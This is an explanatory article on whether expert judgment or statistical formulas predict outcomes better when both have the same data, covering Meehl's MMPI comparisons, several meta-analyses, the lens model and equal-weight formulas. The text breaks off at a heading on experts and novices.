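# Experts versus algorithms on equal information: when experts can win and what controlled tests show

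## What makes a comparison between an expert and an algorithm fair?

Doctors, parole boards, bank lenders and admissions officers all have to predict how a particular case will turn out, often from little information. An algorithm can often do the same job. An algorithm here means any fixed procedure that turns data about a case into a prediction or a decision, from a sum that a clerk works out on paper to a large AI model. Since the 1920s, researchers have given the same cases to experts and algorithms and compared their accuracy. Psychologists call this "clinical versus statistical prediction", because much of the early work took place in mental hospitals and student counseling offices. People have argued over the results from the beginning, and much of the argument is about what makes a comparison fair.

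One well-known contest used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire whose answers boil down to a profile: a row of scores on scales with names like paranoia and hysteria. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Every patient had a clear diagnosis, either psychosis or neurosis, and roughly half were psychotic. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, set their ratings beside a formula that needs only five of the scores:

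L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

Each abbreviation stands for one scale (Pa is paranoia, Hy is hysteria). A patient with scores of 50, 65, 70, 60 and 68, in that order, gets 50 + 65 + 70 − 60 − 68 = 57, no matter who does the sum. A higher total suggests psychosis, and a cutoff turns the total into a diagnosis. A psychologist looks at the same scores and forms an impression.

### Where the question came from

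In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) date the earliest comparison they could find to 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees, counted how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable for each man, and compared the tally with prison psychiatrists' forecasts.

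Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of college grades was closer to a proper experiment. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of it. The subjects were 162 freshmen who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in the fall of 1939. To predict each student's grades, a clerk put high school rank and a college aptitude test score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Five counselors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades. Besides the clerk's two numbers, they had an interviewer's notes, further aptitude tests, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and siblings. The counselor also interviewed the student.

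The counselors' predictions correlated .35 with the men's first-quarter grades and .69 with the women's, while the clerk's correlated .45 and .70 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Grove and Meehl call the difference for men significant, but Meehl originally reported no significant difference between the methods. With only 73 men in the sample, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so the earlier reading looks safer. Even on that reading, the clerk predicted about as well with two numbers as the trained counselors did with a whole dossier.

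Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* drew a general question from scattered studies like this one. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that Meehl limited the question to problems with a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed body of data, such as whether a man will break parole. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is causing a patient's distress.

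Some practitioners replied that the controversy was needless because they used both methods. Grove and Meehl grant that this is true of research, where ideas come from both clinical work and statistics. But the reply does not help someone who has one applicant's file and must combine the facts in it somehow.

### Collecting data and combining data

Making a prediction involves gathering facts and then combining them into a single answer. The dispute over experts and algorithms is mainly about the second step. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) uses "clinical" and "statistical" to refer to two ways of combining data, regardless of where the data came from. Expert judgment, which the older literature calls clinical judgment, means combining the facts in one's head, while mechanical prediction uses an explicit procedure that always gives the same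 answer for the same data.

A formula can therefore use what an interview reveals, provided someone records it in a form the formula can take. Some of the early inputs were very subjective. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the duration of the psychosis to whether the patient had an "oral-erotic" or an "anal-erotic" character, a judgment only a psychiatrist of the psychoanalytic school could have made.

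Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which Dawes and colleagues summarize, separates how well pathologists observe features from how well they combine them. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and also rated each slide's overall severity. Einhorn then built formulas from the nine ratings. The formulas predicted survival time modestly well, while the overall ratings hardly predicted it. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined it themselves. Because the formulas depended on the pathologists' nine ratings, the result is not an argument for removing the pathologists.

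The line between coding information and combining it is not always clear, as Dawes and colleagues concede. Suppose a clinician records that a patient's manner "doesn't hang together". Dawes and colleagues ask whether an overall impression of this kind is an input or already combines several inputs. Technology also moves the line. Recht points out that "machine-readable" meant something very different in 1954, and that language models can now process detailed electronic health records. Much of the information that once needed a human coder can now go directly into an algorithm.

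### Meehl's two conditions

Dawes, Faust and Meehl say that in a fair test, the expert and the algorithm must work from the same data, and the algorithm must not benefit from chance patterns in the cases used to build it. They set out both conditions in a 1989 article and again in their 1993 chapter, and credit them to Meehl's book.

The first condition applies to the case data, the recorded facts about the particular case. The expert and the algorithm can differ in training and experience. A psychologist reads an MMPI profile after years of seeing patients, while a formula uses weights that somebody worked out from old records. Nobody could equalize these backgrounds, because a formula can't gain clinical experience and an expert without her experience would no longer be an expert. The test compares how well the two use the file with their existing backgrounds. Allowing these differences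 helps the algorithm as well as the expert, because its designers may have had hundreds of past cases with known outcomes, and few clinicians get such systematic feedback.

The second condition exists because a rule (here, a simple algorithm with few inputs, such as a weighted sum with a cutoff) can look better than it is. Weights adjusted to fit one batch of cases will partly fit chance patterns in that batch. In one study that Meehl reviewed, skilled readers of case records rated several factors from first interviews, and a crude index of those ratings correlated .62 with the clients' later progress. The correlation fell to .52 on 47 new cases.

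The usual safeguard is cross-validation, which tests a rule on cases not used to build it. Dawes and colleagues accept two alternatives. The designers can fix equal weights in advance, much as Burgess did when he counted factors, or use a sample so large that a new one would hardly change the weights. A formula can also correct for chance. With k predictors and n cases, pure noise will on average appear to explain k/(n − 1) of the variation in outcomes. For 10 predictors and 51 cases, that is 10/50, or 20 percent. If the rule seems to explain 36 percent, the corrected figure is (0.36 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 20 percent, so almost half of the apparent success was luck. Meehl admitted that some of the studies in his book had skipped cross-validation, but noted that many of the others used crude weights that put the statistical side at a disadvantage.

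Researchers have broken the first condition more often, and nearly always in the expert's favor. Grove and Meehl report on 136 studies. In most of them, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, as Sarbin's counselors did, and in none did the formula have more. These tests are still useful because we know which side the bias favors. If the expert fails to win despite having more information, the failure can't be explained by the formula having better access to the facts. But if the expert wins, we can't tell whether the expert's reasoning or the extra information was responsible.

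In an intensive care example from Dawes and colleagues, a doctor's forecasts beat a standard scoring system. The doctor had taken the patient's history and done a physical examination, and may have noticed signs that the system did not include. If someone had coded those signs and added them to the system, it might have beaten the doctor. When each side has facts the other lacks, the result is hard to interpret whoever wins, and Grove and Meehl left such studies out.

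They also insisted that both sides judge the same cases. In some experiments, clinicians could skip the hardest patients by reserving judgment, while the formula had to predict for everyone.

### Four things "equal information" can mean

Meehl's first condition ensures that the expert and the algorithm have the same case data. People who call a test unfair often have another kind of equality in mind, so it helps to distinguish four kinds.

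Equal case data means the expert and the algorithm get the same recorded facts. The intensive-care comparison does not meet this condition because the doctor had side information, meaning facts that help predict the outcome and are available to the expert but not included in the algorithm's inputs.

Equal background knowledge would mean that the expert and the algorithm have the same knowledge of the world and the field, apart from the facts of the case. A short formula cannot meet this standard because it contains only a choice of inputs and some weights. A general-purpose AI model has learned from a vast range of text and may have absorbed more of the medical literature than the doctor has, so it is hard to say which of them has more background knowledge.

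Tools and time can also differ. An expert may have to answer in seconds, or without the reference books and colleagues she would normally consult. Making tools completely equal would defeat the purpose of the comparison, because a psychologist who was given a calculator and the formula, and told to follow it, would give the same answers as the formula.

Finally, a fair comparison requires the expert and the algorithm to make their predictions independently. If an expert sees the algorithm's prediction before giving her own, the test measures how well she uses advice. The same problem arises when the algorithm's inputs include a doctor's opinion.

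In the MMPI study, both sides worked from the same profiles and neither saw the other's verdict, but their background knowledge and working conditions differed. The psychologists' training included a belief, common among MMPI users, that the pattern across the scales matters more than any sum of them. Each psychologist also had to judge 861 profiles. Goldberg lists boredom and fatigue among the things that make a clinician's judgments vary, and neither affects a sum. So a critic can accept that the data were the same and still doubt that the test shows what a rested psychologist would do with one patient. In a later experiment, psychologists judged such profiles with the rule in front of them, so the case data were still equal but the judgments were no longer independent.

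### Measuring who was right

Several measures of accuracy are common in this literature, and they can rank the same two competitors differently. For example, a rule might sort 100 hypothetical patients as follows.

| | Rule gives "psychotic" | Rule gives "neurotic" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is psychotic | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Patient is neurotic | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The hit rate is the share of cases judged correctly, here 30 + 48 out of 100, or 78 percent. It is easy to understand but can mislead when one diagnosis is rare. If only 5 patients in 100 were psychotic, someone who called everybody neurotic would score 95 percent without identifying any of the psychotic patients.

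Sensitivity and specificity avoid this by treating the two groups separately. Sensitivity is the share of psychotic patients the rule labels psychotic, here 30 of 40, or 75 percent. Specificity is the share of neurotic patients it labels neurotic, here 48 of 60, or 80 percent. If a psychologist correctly labels 36 of the 40 psychotic patients but only 39 of the 60 neurotic ones, her sensitivity is 90 percent, her specificity 65 percent and her hit rate 75 percent. She may be a slightly worse judge than the rule, or she may just be readier to say "psychotic". Lowering the rule's cutoff would make it label more patients psychotic too.

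The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve deals with this problem by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen psychotic patient scores higher than a randomly chosen neurotic one. Suppose two psychotic patients score 70 and 50, and two neurotic patients score 55 and 40. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order (only 50 against 55 is wrong), so the area is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An expert who answers only yes or no supplies a single point on the plot, so the fair test is whether that point lies above or below the algorithm's curve.

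The validity coefficient is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If a counselor predicts that four students will get grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they get 2, 1, 4 and 3, the coefficient is .60. Goldberg used it for the MMPI profiles, where the formula reached .44 and the typical psychologist .28. It suited that task because it does not penalize a psychologist for expecting too many or too few psychotic patients overall. For other purposes this is a weakness, since adding half a point to every grade a counselor predicts would leave the coefficient unchanged. To compare hit rates with validity coefficients, Grove and Meehl treat the difference between hit rates of 50 and 60 percent as about equal to the difference between coefficients of .50 and .57.

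All these measures describe performance over many cases, and some critics have objected to that. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Allport held that he either will or won't, for reasons that lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to this line of thought in 1952 that if every patient were unique in that sense, the clinician's experience of earlier patients would be worthless too. Meehl agreed more with Hill. He accepted that a clinician might notice something no statistical table contains, but thought one should still count how often such insights prove correct.

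Recht accepts the count but thinks that scoring by averages largely decides the result in advance, because it favors a rule that fits past averages. His objection is strongest where one terrible mistake outweighs many small successes. Researchers can account for this by penalizing some errors more than others, as long as they set the penalties before they see who won.

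## Who is more accurate when both judge from the same data?

### Profiles, brain tests and biopsy slides

Meehl chose the MMPI task because a simple sum of scores should have done badly on it if the test's users were right about the importance of the overall pattern. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) report that the sum of five scores, with totals of 45 or more counted as psychotic, diagnosed 70 percent of the patients correctly. The 29 psychologists averaged 62 percent, and the best of them got 67 percent.

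The sum's advantage over the average psychologist is more substantial when both are compared with making the same diagnosis every time. About 47 percent of the patients were psychotic, so calling every patient neurotic would have been right 53 percent of the time. The average psychologist improved on that by 9 percentage points and the sum by 17.

Goldberg also compared the formula with the psychologists in each of seven patient samples. The formula beat the typical psychologist in six of them. In the other, a group of 92 patients, its validity coefficient was .39, against .43 for the typical psychologist. The best psychologist in a sample beat the formula in three of the seven, but the top scorer changed from sample to sample, so nobody could have known in advance whose opinion to trust. Over all 861 patients, the formula reached .44 and the most accurate psychologist .39, while averaging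 the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave .35.

The study measured accuracy against the diagnosis on record, which is a weakness because a psychiatrist who had seen a patient's MMPI might have let it shape that diagnosis. Goldberg marks three of the samples as free of this contamination. The formula beat the typical psychologist in all three, by .45 to .16, .46 to .15 and .27 to .20, so contamination can't explain its success.

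Goldberg also tested whether practice would help the psychologists, giving judges more profiles with immediate feedback. After 4,000 practice judgments, they still had not caught up with the rule. In a 1969 abstract that Alpha Architect (2013) reprints, Goldberg reviewed ten years of work on the problem and reported that neither experts nor more complex statistical methods had done better than a simple weighted sum.

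Leli and Filskov's 1984 study of progressive brain dysfunction, which the 1989 article also describes, produced a wider gap. They derived a rule from the intelligence-test results of one set of cases, and it correctly classified 83 percent of a new set. Using the same test results for the new cases, experienced clinicians classified 58 percent correctly and inexperienced clinicians 63 percent. The five-point difference between the two groups of clinicians may be due to chance, but there is no sign that experience helped.

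Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease also tested its formulas on new cases. Three pathologists rated the slides of 193 patients. Einhorn built formulas from the feature ratings and survival times of the first 100 patients, and the formulas predicted survival better than the overall severity ratings did for the other 93. The comparison favored the formulas, because Einhorn had fitted them to survival but had asked the pathologists to rate how severe the disease looked, not to predict survival. Still, the severity ratings had almost no relation to survival, so they were of little use for a prognosis.

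### The 136 studies

A few experiments can be picked to suit any argument. By 1993, when Dawes and colleagues could list comparisons from ten fields, the better guide was meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. The best-known meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), gives the full analysis of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl had described in 1996.

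Grove and colleagues included studies of human health and behavior, from medical diagnosis to success in a job, but excluded forecasts of things like the weather and stock prices. The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons. Because some studies reported many more comparisons than others, they reduced each study to a single effect so that all studies counted equally. They put hit rates and correlations on a common scale, and counted a study as a draw if experts and algorithms differed by less than roughly the gap between hit rates of 50 and 60 percent.

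| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm clearly more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| About equal | 65 | 48% |
| Expert clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

Grove and colleagues found that the algorithm was clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of studies and the expert in 6 to 16 percent, depending on the method of analysis. On average, the algorithms were about 10 percent more accurate.

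The most common result in the table is a draw, and experts seldom win by much, though people often summarize this literature as "algorithms beat experts". The algorithms kept their advantage across most of the differences between studies that one might expect to matter, including whether the judges had medical or psychological training and whether they were novices or had years of experience. Having more data than the formula did not help the experts.

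The experts fell further behind the algorithms when the data included a clinical interview. A clinician might learn something from an interview that no test records, but the interview also produces a strong impression of the person, and much of that impression may have nothing to do with the outcome. A job candidate, for example, can be charming or nervous for reasons unrelated to how well he will do the job. People find it hard to discount such an impression after spending an hour with someone, whereas a formula gives the interview rating a fixed weight, often a small one, or leaves it out.

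A second large meta-analysis, published by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effects from 67 studies. In the most rigorous subset, with 48 effects, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than the practitioners. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal* reports that the advantage was 17 percent for predictions of violent or criminal behavior.

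The typical 13 percent advantage of statistical methods in mental health is probably a relative increase, equal to about 6 percentage points. That is a small advantage for one patient, but it adds up over thousands. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, a companion study of whether experience makes clinicians more accurate, pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found an effect of d = .12, meaning that more and less experienced clinicians differed by about an eighth of a standard deviation. It describes this as an increase in accuracy of almost 13 percent. That figure makes sense if one converts d = .12 in a standard way into success rates of 53 and 47 percent, because 53 is almost 13 percent more than 47, though only 6 percentage points higher. It seems likely that the 13 percent for statistical methods comes from the same conversion.

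The companion study also suggests that experience makes clinicians slightly more accurate, but the effect is small enough that a single experiment like Leli and Filskov's could easily miss it.

### Hiring and admissions

Employers and universities are good places to study prediction because they have records of how the people they chose turned out. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) collected 17 studies with 25 samples. Its rules for including a study were close to Meehl's. The expert and the algorithm had to work from the same information as far as possible, and the algorithm could never have facts that the expert lacked. It also excluded results for formulas whose designers had chosen the inputs after seeing which ones worked. The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and many had more information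 about the applicants than the formula used.

The average validity coefficients were as follows.

| Outcome | Algorithm | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion and other advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The largest practical difference is in predicting job performance, where the algorithm's correlation was .44 and the experts' was .28, which Kuncel and colleagues describe as an improvement of more than 50 percent. Squaring these correlations shows that the algorithm accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in performance and the experts for about 8 percent, so even the algorithm left about four-fifths unexplained. For an employer that hires 30 percent of its applicants, Kuncel and colleagues estimate that letting experts combine the data loses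 a quarter of what the selection system contributes to good hiring.

The near-tie in the last row is due to one small study. Other academic outcomes include faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and degree completion, and the experts' figure covers only 161 students. Robertson and Hall's 1964 study contributed 38 of them. In it, faculty ratings correlated .74 with later achievement, compared with .54 for the formula. Without those 38 students, the experts' average falls from .46 to about .38. The formula had the higher correlation in the other 24 samples, though by only .01 in one of Sarbin's groups.

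Some of these margins may be too large, because many of the studies skipped cross-validation and one group of job candidates, for whom the formula's correlation was .78, had only 35 members. Kuncel and colleagues applied a milder and a stricter statistical correction for this. Under the stricter one, the algorithm's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not move ahead on either. Two other problems tend to shrink the correlations and the gap between them. Supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of how well someone works, and nobody can observe the performance of rejected applicants. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for either problem.

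### Doctors who can see the patient

In medicine, recent reviews have been more favorable to the experts. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, compared doctors with diagnostic rules, which are short checklists or scores that help decide whether a patient needs further tests. They found 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons, and included only rules that had been tested on patients other than those used to develop them.

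Sanders and colleagues measured how many patients each method cleared (classified as not having the disease) and how many of the cleared patients were in fact ill. Both measures matter because clearing more people saves tests and missing fewer ill people saves lives. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases, and in 9 of these 36 the rule cleared more people. The rule missed more cases in 8 comparisons and fewer in 2. No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients by a statistically reliable margin in any comparison.

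A few of the individual results show how different the draws and trade-offs can be.

| Rule (suspected condition, number of patients) | Doctors: sensitivity / specificity | Rule: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Wells score (blood clot in the lung, 7,940) | 69% / 70% | 68% / 72% |
| PERC rule (blood clot in the lung, 8,138) | 71% / 69% | 96% / 25% |
| Leibovici rule (bacteria in the blood, 257) | 53% / 84% | 97% / 60% |
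| CHALICE criteria (head injury in children, 1,065) | 95% / 86% | 89% / 57% |

The Wells score and the doctors performed almost identically. The PERC rule was far more cautious than the doctors: it would have missed about 140 fewer clots but sent about 3,500 more patients for testing, roughly 25 extra patients for each extra clot found. Doctors could also have missed fewer clots by testing more patients if they had lowered their threshold, which the researchers had set at a 15 percent chance of a clot. Sanders and colleagues think such differences in threshold explain most of the trade-offs they found, so neither method is necessarily better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

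The study design helped the doctors, who appeared to clearly beat the rules on children's head injuries. Doctors were counted as suspecting an injury if they ordered a scan, and a child sent home without a scan would count as a missed case only if the injury came to light later. Other flaws favored the rules. In many studies, researchers worked out the rule's answer afterward from the records and may have known who had turned out to be ill. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

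The doctors and the rules in these comparisons also didn't have quite the same information. Sanders and colleagues included only tests with actual patients, which ruled out experiments in which a doctor and a rule work from the same written file. A doctor in an emergency room can see how ill someone looks, while the rule gets a handful of recorded items. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors had also filled in a structured form, something like the rule's own checklist, which can improve a diagnosis by making sure that they don't forget a relevant sign.

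The pattern is similar for prognosis. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies in which clinicians and statistical models predicted what would happen to patients. The median area under the ROC curve was .73 for the models and .71 for the clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favored the models, 35 favored the clinicians, and 58 showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated, but only four studies compared calibration. If predictions are well calibrated, about 20 percent of the patients given a 20 percent risk of dying will die. Of the 41 studies, 39 had a high risk of bias.

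Doctors predict death in intensive care more accurately than scoring systems do. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies of predictions made within 24 hours of admission. It compared accuracy using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a method predicts death for a patient who dies, divided by the same odds for a patient who survives. The doctors' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.08. For example, if a scoring system correctly identifies 70 percent of the patients who die and 80 percent of those who survive, a method with 1.92 times its odds ratio would identify about 82 percent of those who die and the same 80 percent of survivors. However, intensive care doctors have a great deal of information that the scoring systems don't use, and they influence the outcome by deciding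 how long to continue treatment.

Some findings suggest that experts lose on equal data but catch up when they can see more. Grove and colleagues found that extra data did not help experts, so the two findings can't both hold everywhere. The kind of extra data may explain the difference. In psychology it often came from an interview, which may mislead as much as it informs, while a doctor at the bedside sees fresh physical signs that bear directly on whether the patient will live. None of these reviews tests that explanation.

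More recent reviews have studied another kind of algorithm. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares clinicians with general-purpose AI models. These models have wide background knowledge, so their results are weak evidence about whether a short rule can match an expert who reads the same file. The 2024 review of prognosis affects the answer to that older question more than any newer work does, but only for medicine.

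### What a tie is worth

When an expert and an algorithm are equally accurate, the algorithm is the better choice in practice if it is much cheaper. If an admissions office has 2,000 applicants and two readers each spend 20 minutes on every file, the reading takes more than 1,300 hours. If a sum of grades and test scores predicts the students' results equally well, those hours add nothing to the accuracy of the predictions. By this reasoning, the 65 draws in Grove and colleagues' count belong with the algorithm's 63 wins, and an organization that cared only about accuracy and cost would have chosen the algorithm in 128 of the 136 studies.

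Setting up a simple rule need not be difficult either. Small employers sometimes object that they have too few past hires to work out a formula. Kuncel and colleagues answer that these employers can take the weights from published research, or have several experts agree on the weights in advance and then apply them to every applicant.

The argument for using a rule is weaker when an expert has to be there anyway. An emergency doctor will examine a patient with chest pain whether or not a rule exists, so the rule saves little of the doctor's time and adds a form to fill in. Any savings must come from fewer scans or fewer missed cases. A hospital that adopted Einhorn's formulas would still have had to pay a pathologist to rate every slide.

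"About equal" can also cover differences that matter. Under Grove and colleagues' definition, a method that was right 55 percent of the time would tie with one that was right 50 percent, but over 10,000 parole decisions the second would make 500 more mistakes. In small studies, even a large difference can be counted as a tie. One of the studies in Sanders and colleagues' review tested a rule for active tuberculosis on 119 hospital patients, 11 of whom had the disease. The rule identified all 11 and the doctors identified 7, but with so few cases the difference in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant, and Sanders and colleagues counted the two as similar. A hospital would want a larger study before choosing between them on price.

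## Why do simple rules beat experts who see the same data?

A sum of five MMPI scores contains no insight into psychosis that a trained psychologist lacks. If the sum predicts better, the psychologist must be losing accuracy somewhere between the scores and the diagnosis. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century, helps to find out where. It describes a judge who cannot see the outcome and has to infer it from cues, such as MMPI scores for a diagnosis or test results for a student's later grades. In 1964 psychologists expressed the model as an equation.

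### The lens model equation

Suppose a counselor predicts college grades from high school rank and an aptitude test. A researcher can fit two weighted sums of these cues to the same group of students. One has the weights that best predict the students' actual grades, and the other has the weights that best reproduce the counselor's predictions. Neither will fit perfectly, so every grade consists of a weighted sum plus a leftover, and so does every prediction by the counselor. Four correlations describe the situation:

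- Re is the correlation between the first sum and the actual grades. It measures how well a linear formula (a weighted sum) predicts the outcome.
- Rs is the correlation between the second sum and the counselor's predictions. It measures how consistently the counselor follows a linear policy.
- G is the correlation between the two sums, or how well the counselor's formula matches the one that works.
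- C is the correlation between the two leftovers. It measures what the counselor captures beyond the formulas.

The counselor's accuracy r, the correlation between predictions and grades, is then

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The derivation starts by scaling grades and predictions so that each has a variance of 1. The weighted sum for grades then has a standard deviation of Re, and its leftover has a standard deviation of √(1 − Re²), because the two variances add up to 1. The counselor's predictions split the same way, with Rs in place of Re. The correlation between grades and predictions is the total of four covariances, one for each pairing of a part of the grade with a part of the prediction. Two are zero because least squares, the standard fitting method, produces leftovers that are uncorrelated with every cue and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues. The other two are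 the covariance of the weighted sums and the covariance of the leftovers. Each equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which gives the two terms of the equation.

If Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7, G = 0.9 and C = 0, the counselor's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. The second weighted sum, which imitates her, follows her policy with perfect consistency, so Rs becomes 1, the second term disappears, and the accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This copy is much more accurate than the counselor, although its weights come entirely from her predictions. Correcting the weights as well would add only 0.06, since the best formula reaches 0.6.

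The copy also leaves out anything the counselor knows that a weighted sum can't express. For her to match the copy, the second term would have to add the missing 0.162. Since √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 and √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.714, C would have to be 0.162/(0.8 × 0.714), or about 0.28. To match the best formula, she would need a C of about 0.39.

An expert's special knowledge would therefore show up in C. C would be positive if the counselor knew that a high test score combined with a poor class rank is a bad sign, or if she had side information, such as which high schools grade generously. But the part of her judgments that a weighted sum doesn't capture also includes her lapses and changes of mood, which bring C closer to zero. A low Rs doesn't always mean that a judge is erratic, because someone who applied a complicated rule perfectly would also be hard to imitate with a weighted sum.

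### Copies of experts

In 1923 Henry Wallace, later Franklin Roosevelt's vice president, proposed modeling the thinking of corn judges with weighted sums. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a model "bootstrapping".

Goldberg modeled each of the 29 psychologists in the MMPI study by fitting a weighted sum of 11 scales to that psychologist's ratings. The models used no information about the true diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. The gains were modest, with a typical validity coefficient of .28 for the psychologists and .31 for the models. No model gained more than about .07, and no psychologist outperformed his model by more than about .01. When Goldberg built the models from a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 79 percent still predicted better than the psychologists.

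Goldberg's averages (Re = .46, G = .68, Rs = .77, C = .08) show where the typical psychologist lost accuracy. The best weighted sum could reach .46. Poor weights lowered that by about .15 and inconsistency by about another .07, while knowledge outside the formula added back about .05. Inconsistency explains why the copies beat the psychologists, but the psychologists lost more accuracy by giving the scales the wrong weights. They would have needed a C of about .13 to match their copies.

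When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, copying no longer helped. The average rating scored .35 and its copy .33. We would expect this if the copies beat individual psychologists by removing inconsistency, because averaging had already removed most of it.

An expert can appear to have knowledge beyond a formula when the formula is badly built. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74 percent of the time on average, and the weighted-sum formulas that copied their judgments were right 72 percent of the time. In Libby's analysis, 77 percent of the officers beat their copies, which made bankers look like an exception. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which a weighted sum handles badly, and rescaled them. After that, 72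 percent of the copies beat the officers.

A formula that copies experts' judgments well doesn't show that the experts add up weighted scores in their heads. The 2026 paper *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* argues that researchers in this tradition modeled how accurate people's judgments were but neglected the mental process that produced them. This hardly matters for predicting a diagnosis, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to train better psychologists.

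### Equal weights

The success of the copies suggests that experts have sound policies but apply them unreliably. Dawes pointed out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a copy might instead win simply because any formula is perfectly consistent, whatever its weights. He and Bernard Corrigan had already tested this by generating 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five prediction tasks, fixing only the direction in which each cue should count. They also tried equal weights. The correlations with the true outcomes were as follows.

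| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis from the MMPI | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
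| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the copies overall, and equal weights beat the copies every time. Apparently the judges' policies were useful because they identified which cues to look at and whether each counted for or against, while the judges' views about how much each cue should count added little or did harm. Some of the numbers are less reliable than they look. For example, the .19 for the Oregon admissions committee comes from only 23 students. The Illinois figure is more reliable because it averages 80 judges, every one of whom did worse than his or her copy.

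Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases similarly. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate .80. If X and Y correlate .50, as two measures of academic ability might, the two sums correlate .93.

Adding up weak cues can also produce a fairly strong prediction. With M cues, each on a standard scale, the correlation between their plain sum and the outcome is

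M × (average correlation with the outcome) / √(M + M(M − 1) × (average correlation between cues))

If four cues each correlate .30 with the outcome and .20 with one another, the sum of their standardized scores correlates .47 with the outcome (1.2/√6.4). An expert who relies on a favorite cue and partly ignores the others loses much of the improvement from .30 to .47.

Equal weights work only if someone knows whether a higher value of each cue predicts a higher or lower outcome, and that direction stays the same whatever the other cues are. The relationship need not be a straight line. In the ellipse task, the experimenters calculated the true values by multiplying pairs of features and adding the products, but a plain sum of the features still correlated .97 with those values because every feature increased the value. The cues must also be on comparable scales, or an exam scored from 500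 to 800 will outweigh a grade average that runs from 3.0 to 4.0. The cues should not be negatively correlated with one another, because sums with different weights can then rank cases quite differently.

The case for equal weights is strongest when data are scarce. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 past cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights do. The study of graduate students' grades had too few, with 90 students and 10 cues, and equal weights predicted better. Goldberg had 861 patients and 11 scales, and fitted weights did much better, at .46 versus .34. The choice of cues also mattered in that study. Goldberg's five-score formula uses equal weights too, apart from the signs, but it reached .44 by leaving out the other six scales.

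### How experts compare with novices

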